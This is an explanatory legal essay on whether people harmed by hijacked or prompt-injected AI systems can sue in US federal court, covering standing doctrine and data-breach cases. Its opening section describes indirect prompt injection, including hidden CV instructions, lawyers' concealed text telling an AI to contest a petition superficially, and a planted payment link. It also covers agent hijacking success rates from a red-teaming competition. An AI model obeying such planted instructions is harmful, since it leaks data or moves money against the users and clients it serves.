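# Can victims of compromised or manipulated AI systems get into court?

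## What goes wrong with AI systems, and what a federal court asks first

Standing is the right to have a court hear one's claim. In US federal courts, plaintiffs have standing only if they have a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Judges developed this rule long before anyone attacked a chatbot, and its leading cases concern endangered crocodiles, a people-search website and foreign surveillance. Lower courts have since applied it to lawsuits against companies that lost their customers' data. AI systems now cause similar losses, and some more unusual ones, and the people who suffer them must pass the same test before a federal judge will consider whether a company was careless.

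### The attacks

Most AI products that read and write text run on a large language model, a program that takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The company that builds the product usually puts its own instructions (the "system prompt") at the top of that text, and the user's request and any documents follow. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a message, page or file, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, takes recruitment software as the example. A firm tells a model to score each CV against its requirements, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore that and approve the candidate for interview. (David C is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.)

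That candidate never touched the firm's software, which is why lawyers and engineers worry more about this "indirect" form than about someone typing a hostile command into a chatbot. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, describe two Brazilian lawyers who hid white text on the white background of a court petition, instructing any AI that read it to contest the petition only superficially. The court's software detected the text, and in May 2026 the court fined the lawyers about $16,500.

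Engineers have fixed this kind of problem before. Telephone switches once took commands over the same line that carried voices, so whistling into the phone could work as a command. AT&T redesigned the system to send commands over a separate channel, as security researcher Bruce Schneier recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases have a similar fix that lets a programmer mark whatever a visitor types as data, so the database never runs it as a command.

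A language model has no equivalent place to put the mark. It handles everything as tokens, or fragments of text, and at each step only predicts the most likely next one. Developers do label which text is trustworthy and train models to respect the labels, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these practices as useful rather than a hard security boundary. Models still mistake text from a low-ranking source, such as a web page, for text with more authority, an error that *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) links to the success of attacks. That paper also cites studies in which persistent human attackers succeeded nearly every time against models with almost perfect scores on standard injection tests. David C doubts that anyone will ever close the gap completely, and Khanna notes in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that OpenAI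 doubts it too.

The amount of damage depends on what the model can do. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending email, running code or making payments, as well as answering questions. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work on a programmer's own computer and concluded that whatever the model outputs runs, by default, with the user's full authority, even when the idea came from a stranger's file. Agent hijacking means taking control of an agent's actions. Khanna mentions one attempt, a PayPal link with complete instructions for a $5,000 payment, left where an agent would read it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses "agent hijacking" only for indirect prompt injection, but a thief who steals an agent's login credentials gains much the same control without fooling the model, so it makes sense for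 the term to cover both.

The best figures on hijacking come from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with CAISI, its British counterpart and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the reverse. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held the competition repeatedly through August 2026, with attackers trying to steal data, destroy it, compromise systems and trigger payments.

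Model theft is a different sort of wrong because the target is the AI itself. It means taking a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its hidden instructions (the system prompt) or its abilities without permission. A rival might get a public chatbot to recite, word for word, a system prompt that its owner spent months refining. A developer can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its ordinary answers, which is called distillation.

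### Who may be hurt

Suppose an accounting firm gives its staff an email assistant, and a hostile message gets it to forward a folder of tax returns to a stranger. The employee who used the assistant may also lose private messages. The firm pays for the clean-up and loses clients. The clients lose control of their records, though they may never have heard of the assistant, and they have no contract with the company that made the model. That company may be a defendant here, but it would be the main victim if the attacker had copied the model instead. The public also has an interest, because job applicants compete against doctored CVs and litigants depend on courts whose software reads the other side's filings.

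All of these people are worse off in some sense. Federal law does not treat them all as injured.

### Injury, cause and remedy

Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts power only over "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court derives the standing requirement from those words. The requirement rests partly on the separation of powers, under which courts settle disputes between parties with something at stake and leave general complaints about how the country is run to Congress and the President.

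The usual statement of the test comes from a suit over the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding a project that may threaten a listed species. In 1986 the government limited that duty to projects in the United States and on the high seas. Conservation groups sued to have it applied abroad again. To show an injury, they offered sworn statements from two members. Joyce Kelly had travelled to Egypt and hoped to go back to see the Nile crocodile. Amy Skilbred had visited Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see the elephants and leopards. When asked for a date, Skilbred could not give one and said that Sri Lanka was in a civil war.

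The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that this was not enough. Justice Scalia's opinion requires an "injury in fact", meaning harm that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. "Some day" intentions did not make the loss imminent. The plaintiff must also be able to trace the injury to the defendant's conduct, and it must be likely, not merely speculative, that a favourable judgment would remedy it.

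Traceability looks like an obstacle in almost every hacking case, because a third party did the hacking. Scalia wrote that when an injury depends on the free choices of people outside the lawsuit, the plaintiff must show that those people have made or will make the choices that cause the harm. He was writing about suits against the government over its regulation of someone else, so the passage does not directly apply to a company whose poor security let a hacker in. Such a company can still use it as its first argument, and the plaintiff can reply that traceability requires less than proving legal causation at trial.

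### Harm that really exists

Spokeo, a website that compiles profiles of people, described Thomas Robins as a well-off married father in his fifties with a graduate degree. Robins, who was out of work at the time, said all of this was wrong and argued that the profile made him look overqualified and expensive. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires certain companies to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, and lets individuals claim $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation without proving a financial loss. An appeals court let Robins proceed because the violation concerned his own rights under the statute.

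In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to two to send the case back because the appeals court had asked whether the injury was personal to Robins but not whether it was concrete. Justice Alito's opinion says a concrete injury must actually exist. Breaking a statute does not by itself meet that standard. Alito's example was a wrong zip code, which a company might publish in breach of its duties without hurting anyone. Concrete harm need not be physical or financial. For intangible harms, a court considers whether the injury closely resembles one that English or American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue over, and gives weight to the judgment of Congress. A risk of real harm can sometimes be enough.

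Two other Justices' opinions support easier access to court. Justice Thomas, who joined the majority, added that courts historically required no further damage when one private party invaded another's private rights, so a landowner could sue a trespasser who had broken nothing. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought Robins had already described a concrete injury, damage to his job prospects. A commentator in the George Washington Law Review complained that the decision left nearly all the important questions open and supplied no test. The Court returned to concreteness in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about false information in credit files.

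The traditional-harm comparison can matter a great deal to a victim of an AI system. Publishing someone's medical notes clearly resembles a harm that privacy law has long recognized. A traditional counterpart is harder to find when an assistant reads the notes and, as far as anyone knows, does nothing with them.

### Harm that has not happened yet

Some victims sue before the worst has happened, and the strictest of the three decisions deals with such a case. In 2008 Congress made it easier for the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations in the United States, who regularly spoke with people they thought were likely targets, sued the day the law passed. They argued that there was an objectively reasonable likelihood that the government would intercept their conversations.

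In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard by five votes to four. The majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' fear also rested on a chain of five guesses: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this particular law, that the special surveillance court would approve, that the interception would work, and that the plaintiffs would be party to the intercepted conversations. The Justices put no numbers on these steps, but even if each were independent and 80% likely, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

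As a fallback, the plaintiffs argued that they were already spending money to avoid surveillance, for instance by travelling to meet people in person. The majority replied that nobody can "manufacture standing" by paying to avoid a hypothetical harm, since otherwise a plaintiff could get into court just by buying a plane ticket. Lawyers now make the same argument against people who claim typical mitigation costs, such as credit monitoring after a data theft.

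A footnote complicates this. The Court conceded that its earlier cases had not always required literal certainty, and that it had sometimes found standing on a "substantial risk" of harm, which may prompt people to spend money reasonably on avoiding it. It did not say whether this was a separate, easier test, only that these plaintiffs failed both tests to the extent they differ. It added that a plaintiff relying on substantial risk must still prove facts showing that the defendant created it. Justice Breyer's dissent went further, arguing that certainty had never been the touchstone of standing, a phrase that Vile (2017) singles out in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. Sand proposes in *Standing Uncertainty* that the footnote be read as a rule about expected value, in which a court weighs both the probability and the size of a harm. A 1% chance of losing $50,000 would then count the same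 as a certain loss of $500. This is an attractive way to make sense of the cases, but the majority did not adopt it, and the footnote leaves lower courts considerable discretion.

### When a court decides, and what it leaves undecided

The plaintiff must show standing throughout a case, and needs stronger proof as it proceeds. On a motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end the suit at the start, general allegations of injury may be enough. At summary judgment, when a party asks the judge to rule without a trial, the plaintiff needs sworn statements or other evidence of specific facts. At trial, that evidence must hold up if the defendant disputes it. Kelly and Skilbred lost on their sworn statements, though the same claims might well have survived a motion to dismiss as allegations. In a class action, where a few named plaintiffs sue for many people, the named plaintiffs must show that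 they were injured themselves, not just that some unidentified class member was.

A dismissal for lack of standing does not decide whether the defendant did anything wrong. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court ruled only on standing and never decided whether the Endangered Species Act applies abroad. UC Davis School of Law's *The First of Many Expected Five-Four Rulings at the Supreme Court* points out that in 2013 the Court likewise did not decide whether the surveillance law was valid. A judge could assume that a company gave its AI assistant access to every customer's file with no safeguards, and still dismiss the customers' suit because none of them could show harm. The customers may still be able to sue in state court, since Article III does not bind state courts and some of them have looser standing requirements.

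### Why AI harms fit the test badly

The doctored résumés show how a harm can be spread thinly across many people. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés in which about 1%, or roughly 2,000, contained hidden injections. More than nine in ten of those added invented skills or jobs rather than giving the software orders. Every honest applicant in the same pile lost a small part of their chance at an interview. The number of victims does not by itself keep them out of court, because the Court noted in *Spokeo* that each victim of a mass accident still suffers a personal harm. But hardly any applicant could show that they would otherwise have gotten an interview.

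Other harms are only probable. A 0.5% success rate applies to each attempt, and attackers can easily make many, so the total risk may not be the sort of remote possibility that *Clapper* rules out. If 200 independent attacks with that success rate reached one assistant, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. A user whose assistant reads every incoming email could fairly call that a substantial risk, if there were some way to know how many of the emails were attacks.

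Often there is no evidence of a hijacking, because it can be hard to see. He and Zharmagambetov scored attackers on concealment as well as damage, since most people read only an agent's final reply, and an attack can leave no trace there. Audit logs may not help either. Li and colleagues found that agents write their own, so a victim's evidence could come from the system the attacker controlled. The surveillance plaintiffs had a similar difficulty, since only the government knew whom it was monitoring. Someone suggested at oral argument that the government might tell the judge in private, but the majority called the idea "puzzling" and held that the plaintiffs had to prove standing themselves.

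## Stolen records: TransUnion v. Ramirez and Holmes v. Elephant Insurance

Lawyers who sue over lost data argue mostly about TransUnion v. Ramirez, a Supreme Court case that involved no theft. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sold businesses an add-on that checked each customer's name against the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people.

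### A false alert in 8,185 files

Sergio Ramirez was one of them. In February 2011 he tried to buy a Nissan Maxima in Dublin, California, and the salesman refused because Ramirez's name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car instead. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent a copy that left out the alert, then a separate letter that mentioned it. He cancelled a trip to Mexico and sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the statute at issue in *Spokeo*, on behalf of everyone who had received a similar letter between January and July of that year.

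The class had 8,185 members. The two sides agreed before trial that in those seven months TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of them, including Ramirez. The alerts about the other 6,332 stayed in the company's files. The jury gave every member the same award, more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court held 5–4 in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that only the 1,853 could claim damages for the inaccurate files. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion compared their injury to defamation, which courts have long allowed people to sue over. TransUnion objected that its alert was literally true because it described them only as a "potential match". Kavanaugh answered that the new harm must be closely related to the old one but doesn't have to be identical.

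Nobody outside the company had seen the alerts about the other 6,332 class members. Kavanaugh compared them to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Late in the case, the plaintiffs argued that TransUnion's employees and printing contractors had seen the files. He rejected this in a footnote, partly because defamation cases generally require evidence that someone read the document and did not merely process it. Defendants may well cite that footnote in AI cases where a model takes in a record but no person looks at it, because that seems a very clear example of mere processing.

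The 6,332 plaintiffs also argued that they had been at risk because TransUnion could have sent out their alerts at any time. The majority responded with a distinction that courts now apply in data-breach suits. A person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the harm before it happens, but cannot claim damages for the risk alone. Kavanaugh's example was a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home safely, she cannot claim damages unless exposure to the risk "itself causes a separate concrete harm". The Court took no position on whether anxiety could be such a harm, because these plaintiffs had not claimed any and had not shown that they even knew about the alerts.

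The majority also thought the risk too speculative, but the agreed figures covered only seven of the 46 months for which the plaintiffs could claim. In those seven months, 1,853 of 8,185 reports went out. At that rate, roughly four in five would have gone out over the whole period. The real share was probably lower, because these people had all just asked for their files, which people tend to do when they are about to apply for credit. Kavanaugh called the plaintiffs' version of this extrapolation a "serious argument" but wanted proof about individuals. Justice Kagan, dissenting, did not think it speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

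At the reduced award per person, the decision would cut the class's total from $40 million for all 8,185 members to about $9 million for 1,853.

### How appeals courts judge the risk

The federal appeals courts, called circuits, have applied *TransUnion* to stolen data in different ways. Most circuits cover a group of states, and their rulings bind the federal trial courts there.

Only a few victims of any breach can point to a loss such as a fraudulent loan or an emptied account. Douglas Meal, who teaches cybersecurity litigation at two American law schools, explains in *Time for SCOTUS to Step In* that a suit confined to actual losses would drop nearly everyone from the class. The court would then have to examine each remaining person's loss separately, which makes it nearly impossible to get a class approved. So lawyers look for an injury shared by everyone whose records were stolen. They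 argue that the theft itself invaded people's privacy, or that it left them all at risk of identity theft.

To assess the argument from risk, many courts use a checklist from *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Assocs., LLC* (2021), which the Second Circuit, based in New York, decided two months before *TransUnion*. In 2018 an employee of a company providing mental health services to veterans accidentally emailed a spreadsheet to all of the company's roughly 65 staff. It listed the Social Security numbers, home addresses and birth dates of about 130 current and former workers. Three of the people listed sued. They had cancelled credit cards and paid for monitoring services, but none alleged that the data had left the company.

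The company agreed to settle. The trial judge then raised the question of standing unprompted and refused to approve the deal, since a federal court with no power to hear a case has no power to approve its settlement either. On appeal the Second Circuit agreed that these plaintiffs had no injury, but it accepted that a substantial risk of identity theft can be one before any theft happens. It told courts to consider:

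1. whether someone deliberately set out to get the data;
2. whether anyone has already misused part of the stolen data, even if not the plaintiff's;
3. whether the data is sensitive enough to create a high risk of identity theft, as a name with a Social Security number does.

The court called the first factor the most important. It adopted the reasoning of judges in an earlier case about a department store, who had said that hackers presumably steal customers' private information to misuse it. Only the third factor favored the veterans' workers. Devonne McMorris, the one plaintiff who appealed, said that at least six employees had downloaded the spreadsheet and that one had forwarded the email to a personal address. But she had not raised this with the trial judge, so the appeals court would not consider it.

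The same decision covers mitigation costs, the time and money people spend guarding against a harm that has not happened yet. Reasonable spending on precautions counts as an injury only if the risk is substantial, which it was not in *Clapper*. Mitigation costs therefore cannot make up for a weak claim about risk, but they became more useful to plaintiffs with a strong one after *TransUnion*. A suit for damages now needs a separate present harm, and a bill for credit monitoring can be that harm.

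### The looser courts and the stricter ones

Nancy Bohnak left her job at an insurance agency in about 2014, but the agency still had her Social Security number in April 2021, when a hacker got in through a flaw in another company's software. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan Companies, Inc.* (2023), the Second Circuit let her seek damages although she knew of no misuse of anyone's data. The court used *TransUnion* to decide whether her harm was concrete and *McMorris* to decide whether it was imminent. It found the harm concrete for two separate reasons. Exposing her number to a malicious stranger resembled the old civil wrong of publicly disclosing private facts, and she had spent time and money protecting herself. It found the harm imminent because a deliberate hack that took her name and Social Security number made identity theft likely enough.

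According to the Second Circuit, the First and Third Circuits take much the same approach. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), the First Circuit counted the hours a woman spent monitoring her accounts as harm, at least where she would otherwise have put the time to profitable use. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit counted both distress and spending. Each of these courts also requires a substantial risk, so anxiety about a remote risk would not be enough.

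Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing*, report that in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, found the unauthorised disclosure of sensitive health information sufficient for standing in a data-breach suit. A patient who relies on that ruling can point to the disclosure itself and may not need to predict what the thief will do next.

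Plaintiffs in Georgia have had a harder time. *Georgia Federal Court Holds That to Establish Article III Standing to Sue* (Maatman, Bork and Garippo, 2026) describes a suit against Bitcoin Depot, which runs cryptocurrency ATMs. The judge dismissed it in April 2026 because the named plaintiff had alleged no specific misuse of his own data. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the Eleventh Circuit's precedents, which bind judges in Georgia, typically require specific evidence such as a listing on a criminal marketplace or actual identity theft among the class. One plaintiff alleged "upon information and belief" that criminals had published the stolen data, because such criminals usually do, but the court found this too speculative.

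The Eleventh Circuit is more favorable to breach victims on another point, however. It has held, as Meal notes, that plaintiffs bringing the ordinary state-law claims common in these suits need not identify a traditional harm comparable to theirs. The Ninth Circuit rejected that view in September 2025. The choice of where to sue therefore depends on the type of claim as well as the type of data.

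### Holmes v. Elephant Insurance

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, Maryland, West Virginia and the Carolinas, is strict about when a risk of harm gives a plaintiff standing and fairly generous about when a loss of privacy does. It applied both views in Holmes v. Elephant Insurance, a case against a car insurer.

Elephant's website gave quick quotes. When a visitor typed in a name, address and date of birth, the site filled in the driver's licence number from a database that included motor vehicle records as well as Elephant's own customers. The plaintiffs believe that hackers typed in other people's publicly available details and collected the licence numbers that came back. In about a week in spring 2022, the hackers obtained the numbers of nearly 3 million people. If the plaintiffs are right, the hackers used a feature meant for customers and didn't have to break the software.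 Hijacked AI assistants tend to leak data in the same way.

Four people sued. Two of them, Jaime Cardenas and Christopher Holmes, said they had found their numbers on the dark web, a part of the internet where criminals sell stolen data. The other two, Trinity Bias and Robert Shaw, had found nothing. The trial judge dismissed the whole suit in 2023. In *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025), three Fourth Circuit judges unanimously revived only Cardenas's and Holmes's claims for damages.

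Judge Richardson compared their loss with the public disclosure of private facts. Elephant objected that it had disclosed nothing and was the victim of a crime. Richardson replied that the comparison is between harms, and that much of what a plaintiff must prove has nothing to do with how badly they were hurt. False imprisonment, for example, usually requires intent, but someone trapped in a storage closet for a day by accident has still lost the day. Similarly, people whose numbers go on sale lose control of them no matter who posted them.

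Elephant also pointed to *Baysal v. Midvale Indemnity* (2023), in which the Seventh Circuit had dismissed an almost identical suit because a licence number is neutral information that nobody finds embarrassing. Richardson disagreed, reasoning that the test was whether a person could justifiably want to control who knew the information. People hand their licences to bartenders, but the law of private facts also protects tax returns, which need not be embarrassing. *TransUnion* itself had cited, as an example of a concrete harm, a rule making a political candidate reveal how much he spent on his own campaign.

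Richardson did require publicity. He thought that telling the public differs in kind from telling a few people, so a private leak cannot count as a milder version of a public one. He counted a dark web listing as public because anyone with some computer skill can reach it. He did not think it mattered that a buyer had to pay, since people also pay for newspapers. Bias and Shaw alleged only that some hackers had their numbers, which, as far as the complaint showed, meant a few people.

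All four also argued that they were at risk of future harm, and all four lost on this. Bias and Shaw feared that the hackers would post their numbers too. Richardson treated them like the 6,332 people in *TransUnion*, who could not rely on what had happened to the other 1,853. Cardenas and Holmes feared impersonation, which would require a criminal to buy their particular numbers, find enough other information to build a profile of them, and do it before they moved or renewed their licences. An earlier Fourth Circuit case, *Beck v. McDonald*, had found a 33% risk of identity theft far too low. Richardson therefore required the plaintiffs to allege facts putting the combined probability above 33%, and they had not.

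This is an odd rule for a large breach. At a 30% risk, about 830,000 of the people Elephant notified would be expected to become victims, yet none of them could sue over the risk beforehand. Richardson seems to have noticed the problem. In a footnote, he raised the possibility that a more drastic injury should need a lower probability, which is close to Sand's proposal that courts weigh risks by expected value. But *Beck* bound him, and he took no position. He was more direct about the other appeals courts that had found imminent injury on similar facts, writing that none had worked through the chain of events needed for a particular plaintiff to be harmed.

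Bias and Shaw's last argument was that checking their accounts and worrying had already hurt them. The Fourth Circuit held that neither can support standing unless it responds to an imminent harm. Otherwise, plaintiffs could create standing by spending time, just as they could by spending money, or by alleging distress that defendants would struggle to disprove. Holmes's claim based on extra spam calls failed because the hackers had not taken phone numbers.

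The plaintiffs also wanted the court to order Elephant to improve its security. Richardson relied on a 1983 case in which police had put Adolph Lyons in a chokehold at a traffic stop. The Supreme Court held that Lyons could not seek a court order changing the police's policy without showing that they were likely to choke him again. The plaintiffs had given no reason to think that hackers would return to Elephant in particular, or would get these plaintiffs' data if they did. Cardenas and Holmes could therefore seek compensation for the breach, but not an order requiring better security.

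### The petition that ended in a settlement

Elephant Insurance asked the Supreme Court to review the case on 12 March 2026. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* raised two questions: whether the defendant itself must have committed the act that caused the traditional type of harm, and whether information that is neither embarrassing nor sensitive can qualify. The company had notified 2,762,687 people of the breach, and it told the Court that plaintiffs had filed more than 1,800 data-breach class actions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before. It also drew a comparison with battery, arguing that nobody could sue a defendant who never touched them.

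The comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who carelessly leaves a door open for an attacker may be liable for negligence without touching anyone. Elephant's customers had also sued for negligence, and they cited the privacy tort only to show what kind of harm they had suffered.

The Court never decided the question, because the two sides settled and on 12 May jointly asked it to dismiss the petition. It did so, as Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026) reported on 28 May, and the Fourth Circuit's ruling stands. The Justices do not appear to have taken up another data-breach standing case since. For now, someone whose driver's licence number has been posted on the dark web can sue in federal court in Virginia but probably not in Illinois.

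### Are courts misreading TransUnion?

Meal thinks *Holmes* was wrong about privacy and not strict enough about risk. He agrees with the Seventh Circuit that a licence number is not private, since people routinely show it at hotel desks and airports. He also disputes that the dark web is public. Its sites have long random addresses that search engines do not list, and its markets impose queues, passwords and payment conditions. Buyers must be willing to commit a crime, and any sale is a private dealing between two criminals.

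Meal's best point is that Richardson appears to contradict himself. Richardson found publicity on the ground that a dark web listing reaches the public or comes close to it, but he rejected the risk of impersonation on the ground that nobody can assume an identity thief will acquire any given number. Meal asks how a number can be public if it is unrealistic to suppose that even one thief will buy it.

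I think most lawyers for the plaintiffs would say the two statements are compatible, because a notice in an obscure newspaper is public even if nobody reads it.

The legal test is whether the information was open to the public, not whether a particular buyer turned up. Meal responds that a thief offering stolen goods, unlike a newspaper, does not address the public at large. But a thief who lists a number for sale is offering it to anyone who finds the listing, so the distinction is less clear than he suggests.

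Meal credits the Fourth Circuit with choosing a number for the required risk. He thinks the *McMorris* factors are not a standard, because they don't indicate how probable the harm must be. But he would set the threshold above 50%, because the Supreme Court wrote in 2024 that an injury must have happened already or "be likely to occur soon". His argument relies heavily on the word "likely". The Court also still uses "substantial risk", and people ordinarily call a one in three chance of losing their savings substantial.

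The American privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron have long argued that data breaches cause real harm. In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018) they accept that this harm is intangible, spread over many people and partly in the future, but note that courts already compensate such harms elsewhere. A patient whose doctor misses a tumour can in some states recover damages for a reduced chance of survival, and people can recover for distress alone when someone invades their privacy. People whose data is exposed may also put off buying a house or changing jobs because they expect trouble with their credit record. After *TransUnion*, Solove and Citron argued that the majority had let judges override Congress's decision to give individuals a right to sue.

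The Fourth Circuit's worry about distress that nobody can disprove is fair. Solove and Citron would address much of it by having courts consider how likely and serious the future injury is and whether the victim's precautions were reasonable. A judge can assess whether a sensible person would worry about a stolen Social Security number without measuring how much this plaintiff worried. Solove and Citron's approach is also closer than Meal's to what the First, Second and Third Circuits now do. It has less support in *TransUnion*, where the majority left open whether anxiety could be enough for standing but plainly did not want risk alone to lead to damages.

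### Ten thousand records and an email assistant

Suppose the accounting firm with the AI email assistant has 10,000 clients. A stranger sends the firm a message containing planted instructions, and the assistant replies with a spreadsheet of every client's name, Social Security number and income. A year later, criminals have used the details of 100 clients. The thief has posted the records of another 500 on a dark web market as a sample. Nobody knows what has happened to the other 9,400. The clients sue the firm rather than the assistant's maker, because suing the maker would raise further questions of traceability.

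The cause of the leak affects every client's case. Planted instructions are a deliberate attempt to get data, so the most important *McMorris* factor favours the clients. The firm probably could not avoid this by arguing that the stranger sent the same message to thousands of inboxes and had no interest in these particular people, since Bohnak did not have to show that her hacker was interested in her. But if there were no planted instructions and the assistant had just attached the wrong file, the case would look much more like the veterans' spreadsheet. The clients may need the assistant's logs to show which happened.

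If a client of the accounting firm finds a phone account that a criminal opened in her name, any federal court would treat it as an injury, but she would have difficulty linking it to the leak. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) describes a woman in the same position, who sued a hospital over a 2019 ransomware attack. She discovered the fraudulent account more than four years after the attack and never alleged when the criminal had opened it. In June 2026 the First Circuit accepted the account as an injury but held that she had not plausibly traced it to the hospital. The accounting firm's client should find out when the criminal opened her account and what details they used. If they needed a phone number and the spreadsheet had none, she has the same problem that Holmes had with his spam calls.

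A client whose record is on the dark web may have the easiest case. The Fourth Circuit would let him claim damages, as it did Cardenas and Holmes, whose licence numbers were less sensitive than his tax information. Even the Seventh Circuit would probably accept his claim, since it treated bad credit scores as embarrassing and implied that Social Security numbers might qualify. In Georgia he would need to plead that the record had been seen there, for example through an alert from a monitoring service, because a general allegation that thieves post what they steal would not be enough.

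The outcome for the client whose record merely left the system depends on where she sues. In New York she has a deliberate attack and a Social Security number, which was enough for Bohnak, and the 100 frauds against other clients satisfy the remaining factor. If she paid $200 for credit monitoring, she can claim it. In Virginia she is in the same position as Bias and Shaw. The 100 frauds do not help her, and at 1% of the file they are far below 33%. Her $200 and her anxiety do not count either.

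She might do a little better in Virginia by asking for an order to fix the assistant. The plaintiffs in *Holmes* could not explain why hackers would come back to Elephant. If the firm still runs the same assistant with access to the same folder, and a tester can show that the same trick still works, she has some evidence that it could happen again. She would still have to persuade the judge that someone is likely to try it soon.

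All 10,000 could plausibly claim damages in New York, but at most 600 could in Virginia. If the firm's security software had blocked the outgoing email, none of the 10,000 would have much of a case in either state, because the spreadsheet would have stayed inside the firm, like the letter in the desk drawer.

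## Breaches through an AI supplier: Mercor and Salesloft Drift

The accounting firm's own assistant sent out its clients' records. In two recent breaches, the people affected had dealt with one company, but the thieves got in through AI software made by another. These cases depend on traceability, the link between the plaintiff's injury and the defendant's conduct.

### Mercor and LiteLLM

Mercor is a San Francisco start-up that hires people through an AI-powered platform and pays them for feedback that AI developers use to train their models. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some of its software relied on LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send requests to more than a hundred language models through a single interface.

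In March 2026 attackers tampered with LiteLLM and used it to get into Mercor's systems. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a summary by one of the law firms now suing, reports that they stole several terabytes of data. According to *USA*, a Wall Street Journal article by Bindley (2026), the material allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor was one of many victims, since SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* says "thousands" of companies used the tampered software.

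Lisa Gill sued Mercor in federal court in Northern California on 1 April. Her suit covers more than 40,000 people, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Three weeks later Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The plaintiffs' claims include negligence, invasion of privacy, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit at someone else's expense) and breach of an implied contract (an unwritten promise implied by the two sides' dealings).

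One suit, filed in Texas, also names as defendants Berrie AI, which makes LiteLLM, and Delve Technologies, a compliance-auditing company. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists it as White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp., Delve Technologies and Berrie AI. Mercor is still the obvious target, because the contractors know it and it can probably pay. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, but by July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

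### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, lets clients connect it to their accounts at Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. The connection uses an access token, a string of characters that lets one program access another without entering a password each time.

The attackers did not have to trick the chatbot, because they got in through Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. Security Boulevard reports that they spent several months in the Salesloft and Drift systems before they struck. TechNadu's *Salesloft Drift Breach Extends to Other Connected Systems, Salesforce Sued* reports that from 8 August 2025 to at least 18 August, they used stolen tokens to search companies' data and copy out more login credentials. Google warned that any token stored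 in Drift or connected to it might have been stolen.

Some researchers think the attackers targeted hundreds of technology companies. The number of people affected is harder to establish, because each company held different records. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) describes a suit alleging that the breach exposed more than 72,000 people who had done business with customers of AppFolio, which sells software to the real estate industry. A tenant among them might know only the landlord, not AppFolio or Salesloft. The suit names both companies and is in federal court in Georgia, where judges have been asking for specific evidence of misuse.

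Salesforce has been sued much more often, though many of those suits have nothing to do with Drift. In 2025 criminals also tricked companies' employees into giving them access to Salesforce accounts. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) counted 14 suits that September. The co-defendants included Allianz Life, Farmers Insurance, Workday and TransUnion, the credit agency that Ramirez had sued. Salesforce says nobody broke through its own protections.

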